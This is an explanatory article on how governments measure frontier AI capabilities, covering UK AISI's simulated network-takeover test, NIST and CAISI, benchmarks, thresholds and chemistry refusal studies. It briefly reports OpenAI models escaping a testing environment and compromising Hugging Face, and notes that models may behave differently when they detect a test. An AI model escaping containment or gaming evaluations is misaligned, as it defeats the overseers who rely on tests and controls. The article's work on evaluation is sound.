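# Government involvement in measuring and evaluating frontier AI capabilities

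## What is measured, and who measures it

In government evaluation of frontier AI, public bodies test the most advanced AI models, or get others to test them, to learn what the models can do. The first offices for this work date from around the time of an international summit on AI safety that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two years later there were close to a dozen, according to Hersey and Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. Private companies build almost all of these models and test them too, so officials share the work with the companies whose products they examine.

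A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. The term has no fixed technical boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability alone, with no minimum model size or training compute. The models that count as frontier therefore change from year to year. Cyber capabilities have advanced very fast, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

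### One test and the terms around it

The institute has also built a harder test, "The Last Ones", which measures whether a model can take over a simulated corporate network. According to UK AISI, the network has roughly 20 machines on four subnets, and its weaknesses form a chain of 32 steps. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must explore it and move from machine to machine until it controls everything. A human expert would need about 20 hours. The evaluators tell the model to attack, give it network access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and let it try ten times. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts, and across all ten it averaged 22 steps. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

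This test measures a capability, meaning something a model can do when a person directs it to and supplies the means. A structured test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation. A model can fail one for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as misreading an instruction or running out of budget, so evaluators try to draw out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of government testing bodies, explains that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much tuning on the test's own questions inflates its score. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

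A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The 32 steps are a benchmark, scored by how many a model completes, and the averages of 22 and 16 are comparable because both models faced the same steps with the same budget. Many capability evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, a security expert might spend a week probing one model for ways it could help an intruder, without a fixed list of tasks. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", while many other people call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the exercise an "evaluation".

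The measurement target, which many evaluators call the "measurement construct", is the quantity a test is meant to estimate. For The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, the target is something like a model's ability to take over such a network without human help. The number of steps a model completes is only evidence of that ability. Its makers note that the simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

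A low score can also mislead. The same model failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that represents an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. UK AISI reported that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

This gap also has a statistical side. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, as the trade news site Executive Gov explained, is a model's performance on one fixed list of questions. Generalized accuracy is an estimate of its performance on the wider population of similar questions, and the two can differ. NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks to show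 how to calculate these figures and their uncertainty. The Last Ones is a single network, so even repeated successes on it are weak evidence of how a model would do on small corporate networks in general.

An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for how evaluators run and report a test, whatever the test contains. Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 32 steps, one with a budget of 10 million tokens and the other with 100 million. They will probably publish different scores, and a reader who does not know the budgets may think one team made a mistake. A standard could set the budget or just require both teams to report it. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of this kind, for voluntary use. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results.

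A threshold is a level of capability or computing power at which some action or duty begins. Test results don't determine where it should be, so somebody has to choose it, and the choice affects which models a rule covers. If a rule required a security review for any model that ever completes The Last Ones, it would cover the April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the rule instead required success in at least half of all attempts, it would not cover that version but would cover the newer one, which succeeded in six of ten. Luck also affects the result, since ten attempts are few. A model that truly succeeds half the time would still succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of such trials. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, already relies on a classified threshold of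 this general sort for cyber capability.

### Capability, behaviour and impact

UK AISI's evaluators told Mythos Preview to attack, so its three successes in ten attempts don't show whether it would attack a network without being asked. Specialists call what a model usually does its "propensity". The question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* linked the episode to fresh scrutiny of how evaluators work.

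A model may also refuse to do something it is able to do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, so they often give government testers versions with these safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With the safeguards on, a test of hacking skill would partly measure how often the model refuses.

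Behaviour is the harder of the two to test. A model may act differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested, and the International Network notes that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A correct final result can also hide mistakes made in reaching it. In AP's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the booking was right, so they missed any serious mistakes the agent made on the way.

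Impact is what happens in the world once people use a model. The damage a capable intruder does depends on who can get hold of it, how many networks are as poorly defended as The Last Ones, and how quickly their owners repair them. Tests on a simulated network can't measure these things. Uplift studies partly address impact by measuring how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary means such as an internet search. NIST (2026) introduced a framework in August for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems. Counts of recorded incidents are another source of evidence, which the World Internet Conference used in its analysis of risk.

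A government may want to measure capability, behaviour or impact. An intelligence agency that worries about hostile hackers cares mostly about capability, because hackers will try to get everything they can out of a model. An office that is about to let an AI agent handle citizens' applications has more use for evidence of how the agent behaves, and a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on cyber defence needs some idea of impact. Labels don't reliably show which of these a tester has measured. In the World Internet Conference's glossary, "safety evaluation" covers a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts.

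### Who does the measuring

AP pointed out that one US agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards. No single organization does all three for frontier AI.

Developers are the companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. They can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. In September 2026 the heads of several American firms promised at the White House to keep internal monitoring teams and to commission independent assessments, according to *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (Indian Defense News, 2026).

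Private evaluators work outside both the companies and the state. METR, a nonprofit research group, tracks how well AI performs software engineering. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR's estimate that this ability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publish data comparing models.

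The US government's testing centre sits inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and has had three names. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute following a directive from President Joe Biden in the autumn of 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according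 to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

NIST runs a separate programme that tests models on data they have not seen. It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026).

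UK AISI tests frontier models for the British government and built The Last Ones. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees whether makers of general-purpose models meet their duties under EU law.

These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. China is not a member but has its own institutes. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance,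 helped write the World Internet Conference's report.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, while older regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term refers to the same technology. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties it to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. MeriTalk adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition.

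Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes. The federal usage is unrelated to that meaning. When NIST asks for comments on a draft guide to "SI-driven uplift", it means uplift from the AI models people use now. In May 2026 NIST described its centre's business as "commercial AI systems", but the same phrase on the centre's page is now "commercial SI systems".

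### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit and the United States set up its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 the American institute launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, and in April the two countries announced a partnership between their institutes. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* mentions both the consortium and the partnership. The international network followed in November 2024. In January 2025 Trump repealed Biden's order on AI. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The network met in San Diego in December 2025. NIST published its draft on benchmark evaluations on 30 January 2026, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February. Anthropic announced Claude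 Mythos Preview on 7 April, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June. In July the network met in Seoul and published its first best-practice guide, the Hugging Face break-in occurred, and NIST introduced a programme of tests on unseen data. On 29 September Trump signed the "super intelligence" order, and he and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He created the Super Intelligence Force in October. A report on 12 October, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, said that three CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and the World Internet Conference published its report on frontier AI. By 5 December NIST's draft on uplift was open for comment until 22 February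 2027.

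## Why a government might measure AI, and why it might not

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Jess Whittlestone then worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so the idea came partly from inside a company whose models governments now test. Their case, together with what later writers have added to it, rests on four premises:

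1. Good policy needs to know what AI models can do.
2. Developers and the market supply too little trustworthy measurement.
3. Government has things that others lack, such as classified knowledge of threats and no AI products to sell.
4. Government can do the work competently and report it honestly.

If policymakers need more knowledge of AI capabilities than the market supplies, a government has a reason to see that more measurement happens, but it could pay someone else to do it. Its special assets give it a reason to do the work itself, and it needs competence and honesty to do that work well.

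### The 2021 proposal and what became of it

Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" for gathering information that reduces uncertainty and "monitoring" for doing so repeatedly to reveal trends. They wanted governments to track both systems in use and research progress, through benchmarks, publication counts and estimates of computing power. Outside researchers could do much of the work, but government would set the objectives and keep the core data, partly so that officials would learn to understand the technology. They predicted that without such a scheme, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking and companies would fund measurement that suited their own interests.

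Governments have since adopted the part of the proposal about capabilities and gone further. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to test products that any customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. The British and American institutes now test models before release, often with safeguards reduced. Whittlestone and Clark also expected some security monitoring to use classified data, as Executive Order 14409 does with its cyber threshold. They suggested contests to measure progress in areas that matter to policy, and NIST's 2026 programme of tests on unseen data comes close to that.

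The parts of the 2021 proposal about impact had made less progress by 2023. Its eight pilot projects included a national record of harms from AI systems and a project to track who controls the talent, data and computing power. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, still recommended that the UK government set up a harms repository and monitor computing use. Private groups were doing versions of both jobs, with a nonprofit keeping a database of AI incidents and Epoch AI cataloguing the computing power behind large models.

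### Whether policy needs the knowledge

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments needed to measure AI, just as they need inflation figures to manage an economy. Officials mostly convened experts after a problem appeared, which was too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments unprepared, although researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for more than a decade.

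The proposal's best evidence that measurement changes conduct also comes from facial recognition. In 2018 Gender Shades, an academic project that built on a dataset and a method from NIST, tested commercial systems and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. IBM's response is encouraging but thin evidence, since it shows how one company reacted to one embarrassing result.

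Officials can also have the knowledge and not use it. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's testing centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over. Whittlestone and Clark had warned against a measurement body disconnected from decision-makers. They recommended starting with a clear policy need and a named official who has it, and only then choosing what to measure. So the premise holds best when someone with power faces a decision that depends on the answer.

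Another worry is that official measures steer research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits government datasets and contests with spurring whole lines of work. NIST's MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, became a standard benchmark for AI progress, and the Pentagon's xView helped to stimulate work on satellite images. But Whittlestone and Clark saw this influence as a benefit. They wanted governments to rank systems by fairness or energy use so that companies would compete on those qualities.

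A critic might object to government measurement because officials would be choosing what researchers work on, and because a measure tends to lose value once it becomes a goal. Officials' choice of what to measure may also be political. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, was circulating a draft contract clause on government tests of AI systems. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that the tests would check for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

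Still, measures shape research no matter who creates them. ImageNet, the image-recognition dataset that CSET treats as perhaps the most prominent case of a measure reaching policymakers, came from Stanford University. If government stays out, universities and AI companies will go on choosing the measures that shape research. The objection is stronger against a single official score than against a government that publishes several measures and retires the old ones.

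### Whether the market supplies too little

A public good is something that one person can use without using it up, and that its maker can't easily keep from people who haven't paid. A widely used benchmark fits this description, because a regulator, a hospital and a rival company can all rely on the same published score without paying the people who wrote the questions.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turned this into a small economic model. They treat a score s as a signal of a model's true quality q:

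s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, such as the boost a model gets when test questions have leaked into its training data, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions still distinguish the best models. For a given true quality, the variance of the score is Var(ξ) + σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of ε. If validity falls by half, the random part of the variance quadruples.

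Keeping measurements valid costs money, largely for experts who can write hard questions. Let V(B) be the value of valid measurement to society, I the investment in it and C(I) the cost. Society does best by investing until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefit, or V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I). A private producer collects only a share α of the benefit, so it stops earlier, where α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I). If α is 0.2 and a new set of questions is worth $10 million to society as a whole, its maker would earn $2 million. If the set cost $5 million to write, no company would write it, even though society would gain $5 million overall.

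The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that α is less than one, and Esposito and Zhang list the value of α among the open questions. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It also leaves out donors, who support nonprofit evaluators, and tests with secret questions, whose owners can charge for each run.

Esposito and Zhang's data cover more than a thousand people and come from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. That suggests hard questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't suggest that too few get written. Esposito and Zhang want governments to treat benchmarks as public infrastructure, like NIST's measurement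 standards, and to insulate the institutes that maintain them from the companies whose models those institutes test.

Developers evaluate their own models, and most rules allow this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation, only two of which mention uplift studies. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow evaluation by an independent third party, with some overlap because some rules offer a choice.

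But private evaluators such as METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already publish results without waiting for any government, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this work depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Developers decide what evaluators may test and often what they may publish, and some have withheld details of their models or allowed very little time. Kalkar and colleagues belong to evaluation organisations and would gain from better terms, though they cite several other studies for these complaints. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some private monitoring projects had stopped, while others relied on volunteers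 or on whatever developers chose to disclose.

Most of these faults have remedies that don't require a government laboratory. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum terms that include full editorial control for the evaluator and no payment that depends on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. A government could require terms like these and help pay for the work. The evidence of undersupply is good, but it supports public funding and rules more directly than it supports government testing.

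### What government has that others lack

The Ada Lovelace Institute's first argument for government measurement was that governments have the legal power to obtain information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how it built the training data. Private monitors can only estimate these details, but a government could require developers and cloud companies to report them in a standard form, and could receive confidentially any information too dangerous to publish. The institute also argued that a democratic government is the legitimate judge of which information is too hazardous to share.

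A government's knowledge of threats is harder to replace. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps most people who try fail at, and governments keep much of that information secret. The American agreements of May 2026 make use of this knowledge. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they provide for testing in classified settings and let specialists from several agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

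Other industries offer some guidance on when the state should do the checking. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the auditing in nine regimes, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders would bear the harm. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. The paper concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in AI tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private firms could run many of those that use only its inputs and outputs. It did not measure how well the auditing works in each industry, so the pattern may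 partly reflect habit.

A government may have no AI to sell, but it has other conflicts of interest. The United States buys AI and wants its own companies to lead. The draft contract clause that mentions ideological content would also make suppliers accept "any lawful Government purpose", and a clash over that principle had already led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director of the American testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

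The British and American government testers work by agreement, without compelling companies to take part, so a company could stop cooperating with them much as it could with METR. A government's clearest advantage is its classified knowledge, which matters for a narrow set of dangers such as weapons and cyber attacks. It does little to help measure how well a model teaches children or drafts contracts.

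### Whether government can do the work and report it honestly

The usual doubts are whether a government can get enough staff and computers. Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a public auditor in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. Those people would come from the small pool of experts whose pay Esposito and Zhang studied. Many of these experts hold shares in AI companies, so hiring them brings in the conflicts of interest that public testing is meant to avoid.

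*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them were at most partially independent. A ministry that runs its tests on a cloud company's computing credits would be in a similar position.

Small public teams have nonetheless done respected work. Transformer described the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models do what people intend). The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with finding several flaws and the American centre with none. Companies may not list everything that testers tell them, so the lack of American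 findings means little. The findings credited to UK AISI are better evidence of useful work, because the developers had no obvious reason to credit a government with findings it had not made.

The assumption that a government will report its results honestly is the weaker half of the premise, at least in the United States. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre had still not resumed publishing them in November, when AP reported that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence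 and money.

The known facts are that results went unpublished, not that anyone falsified them. Withholding results still weakens the case for public measurement, because unpublished results can't make up for a shortage of trustworthy public information. A government that tests in secret may inform its own decisions well while leaving hospitals, schools and smaller companies to rely on developers' claims.

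One answer is to keep politicians at some distance from the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions erode the independence of federal agencies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, which would pay fees but could not choose their auditor. Esposito and Zhang would instead keep live questions secret and make everything else public, including who governs the benchmark and how experts write the questions. Their model predicts that this would keep a benchmark valid for longer, but the prediction rests on assumptions, not a trial. Neither plan would stop a government determined to suppress a result, though either would make the suppression easier to see.

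### Five roles and the premises they need

A government can have a role in measurement even if it accepts only part of the argument. There are five main roles, and one agency may hold several.

| Role | Does policy need the knowledge? | Must the market undersupply it? | Must government have something others lack? | Must government be competent and honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Yes | Yes | No | Enough to choose recipients well |
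| Convener | Yes | Partly: others fail to cooperate unaided | Yes: standing with all sides | Fair organisation, little technical skill |
| Setter of standards | Yes | Yes, for common rules | Yes: no stake in the scores | Expertise, but few computers |
| Author of tests | Yes | Yes | Only for sensitive subjects | Expertise, and honest scoring if questions are secret |
| Tester | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full |

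A government can act as a funder, paying other people to build or run tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came close to this role with its contests for self-driving cars and robots, in which outside teams built the machines. But DARPA also set the tasks, which a pure funder would leave to the researchers it pays. A funder needs no secrets and no access to unreleased models. If the public-goods argument is right, money alone would fix part of the shortage of tests. A bad grant also does less damage than a bad official verdict, though politics can still influence who gets the grants.

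A government can act as a convener, bringing testers or companies together. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) describes the government as an "honest broker" that could host contests between AI cyber defence products and protect each participant's intellectual property. The International Network's joint tests are an existing example, and Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in them. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, members shared the work more widely than control over it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record includes no Kenyan runs of the models.

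A government body that sets standards writes the rules for running and reporting tests, as NIST did in its January 2026 draft on benchmarks. It needs to understand testing and be impartial between companies, but it doesn't need to run tests itself. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a broader role, in which a European body would also approve outside evaluators and audit the results of companies and the EU AI Office. That body would need more expertise, because auditing results takes nearly as much skill as producing them.

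An agency that creates its own tests writes the questions or builds the simulated environment. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a current example, the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's programme of tests on unseen data. Anyone could check a score on the old handwritten digits because the images were public. When the data is secret, outsiders have to trust the agency to score honestly.

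A tester runs the models itself and judges what the results mean. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. This role depends on every premise. The agency needs a decision for its results to inform, a reason not to leave the work to private evaluators, access or knowledge that those evaluators lack, and people good enough to draw out a model's full ability. It also needs permission to report its findings, at least to those who have to act on them.

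## Benchmarks and measurement targets set by governments

A government that writes its own tests must decide what to measure before it tests a model. NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmarks recommends that evaluators start by writing down which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). Official advice on this step is scarce and very new. The guide that the international network NAAIMES published in July covers neither how to build an evaluation nor how to interpret its results. In August, NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported.

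### From a worry to a number

Officials who worry that AI models will help someone make a chemical weapon first have to define the harm more precisely, because chemical and biological dangers call for different questions. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a pathogen can spread by itself, while the amount that someone produces and releases limits the damage from most chemicals. There is therefore more reason to include questions about quantity in a chemistry test.

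Next, governments need something they can measure before any harm occurs, such as the share of chemistry questions a model answers correctly, or how much better a beginner does with the model's help. They then write tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. They also need a human baseline, which is a record of how well people do on the same tasks.

A genetics test that NIST (2026) specified in May shows most of these steps on a more ordinary need. Geneticists look for variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a standard reference, and their software makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. NIST turned this checking into a yes-or-no task. The model sees an image of a small region of the genome and a list of variants that supposedly appear there, and it must say whether the whole list is right. There are 10,000 images. The correct answers come from a highly accurate reconstruction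 of the DNA, which combines several sequencing technologies and which experts confirmed. The score is:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

P_miss is the share of faulty lists that the model accepts, and P_false alarm is the share of correct lists that it rejects. A perfect model scores 0 and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

The benchmark's design choices limit what the score means. NIST picked difficult regions of the genome, so the score doesn't estimate a model's error rate across the whole genome. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a clinic might consider accepting a false variant much worse than rechecking a true one. The specification also has no human baseline, so a reader can't tell how well a geneticist would do with the same images.

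ChemBench, an academic chemistry benchmark, ran into this last problem. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* explains that the team could not tell whether a score of 20%, 50% or 80% was impressive until chemists had answered the same questions. The questions described molecules in a text code that few chemists read easily, so the team had to build a website that drew the molecules. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported in 2024 that the leading models beat the 19 participating specialists in every topic but could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge their own performance. Many of the specialists were the team's own colleagues, so the models were compared with a small, convenient group rather than with chemists in general.

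NIST's draft adds that benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well when a person is part of what they test. This is a problem for officials concerned about weapons, who mostly want to know what a person could do with the model.

### Three targets for chemistry

To assess a chemical danger, a government could measure how much relevant knowledge a model contains, how much it helps a novice, or how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

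In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 13 models on several aspects of chemistry. They work for onepot AI, which runs an automated chemistry laboratory. Their knowledge test has 800 questions about the properties of molecules, such as weight or number of rings. At high reasoning settings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, but only when another Anthropic model answered the questions it refused. At the highest setting it refused 75 questions, which lowers its score by about nine percentage points if refusals count as wrong answers. Evaluators should set refusals aside when measuring what the model knows, but a chemist choosing a tool should count them.

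For the refusal test, Wang and colleagues asked models how to make 282 substances, ranging from harmless ones to chemical warfare agents. A simple refusal rate would have rewarded Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which refused nearly every dangerous request and also about 95% of the harmless ones. They therefore calculated an index:

A = √(c × q)

Here c is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and q is the share of dangerous ones that it refuses. Because the two are multiplied, a model that does very badly on either gets a low index. Muse Spark's index is about √(0.05 × 1), or 22%, close to the reported 23%.

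| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Nearly all | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Almost none | Near zero |

The refusal rates come from the highest reasoning setting, while the index averages several settings, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Even so, the models rank very differently in the two columns. The order changes again on a second set of 201 molecules, mostly "designer drugs" that resemble controlled ones, where Fable 5 leads with 80% and GPT-5.5 drops to 67%. Wang and colleagues suspect that some models have memorised which substances are illegal without understanding what makes them harmful.

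Models' knowledge of chemistry was also a poor guide to their judgement in the laboratory. In another part of the study, models had to predict whether reactions the company had run had succeeded. They did worse than a simple statistical formula on almost every type of reaction, and none did significantly better than chance at picking the better of two catalysts. A government worried about someone making a substance would learn little from the first 800 questions alone.

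Measuring how much a model helps novices requires human participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared beginners who could use AI models with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the 95% interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so even a study of this size left it unclear whether the advantage was nearer three times or six. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, so a model's own score can overstate how well a beginner would do with its help.

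The split between knowledge and practical work appears in biology too. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested an unreleased model that scored at or near the top on expert knowledge, above every human expert, but did no better than other frontier models on tasks that required carrying out several steps. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific dangers in 12 fields, responds to the complaint that most earlier benchmarks test recall of facts instead of actionable help.

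### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 with tests in three fields unrelated to weapons. The tests measure whether AI models are good enough for scientific and public work. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and its *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores. Lower scores are better in all three fields.

| Test | What the model does | Trials | First score (95% interval) |
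|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judges from a plot of electrical measurements whether a device holds two dots, one or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30), mean squared error |
| Genome variants | Judges whether a list of variants matches an image | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572), average error rate |
| Public safety | Judges from three video frames whether an emergency is happening | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104), weighted error cost |

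Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and tuning them still takes a lot of expert trial and error. All three scores belong to an openly available model from autumn 2025, which NIST lists only as "Example Model 1". Its genome score is worse than guessing and below the 0.5 it would have gotten by answering "all correct" every time.

The data stay secret because they come from organisations with useful datasets that nobody else can access. An organisation submits its dataset with a task and in return learns how leading models perform on that task. Developers submit models and learn how they compare with others on data that nobody could have trained on. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST handles both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material.

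Anyone who accepts the programme's agreement and rules may take part. Under the road map it published in July, NIST (2026) will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. In the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much they matter. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks.

NIST will publish each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, so the published scores may make the field look better than it is. NIST warns that with so few tasks, nobody should expect similar results on new data. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said much the same about evaluations in general in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

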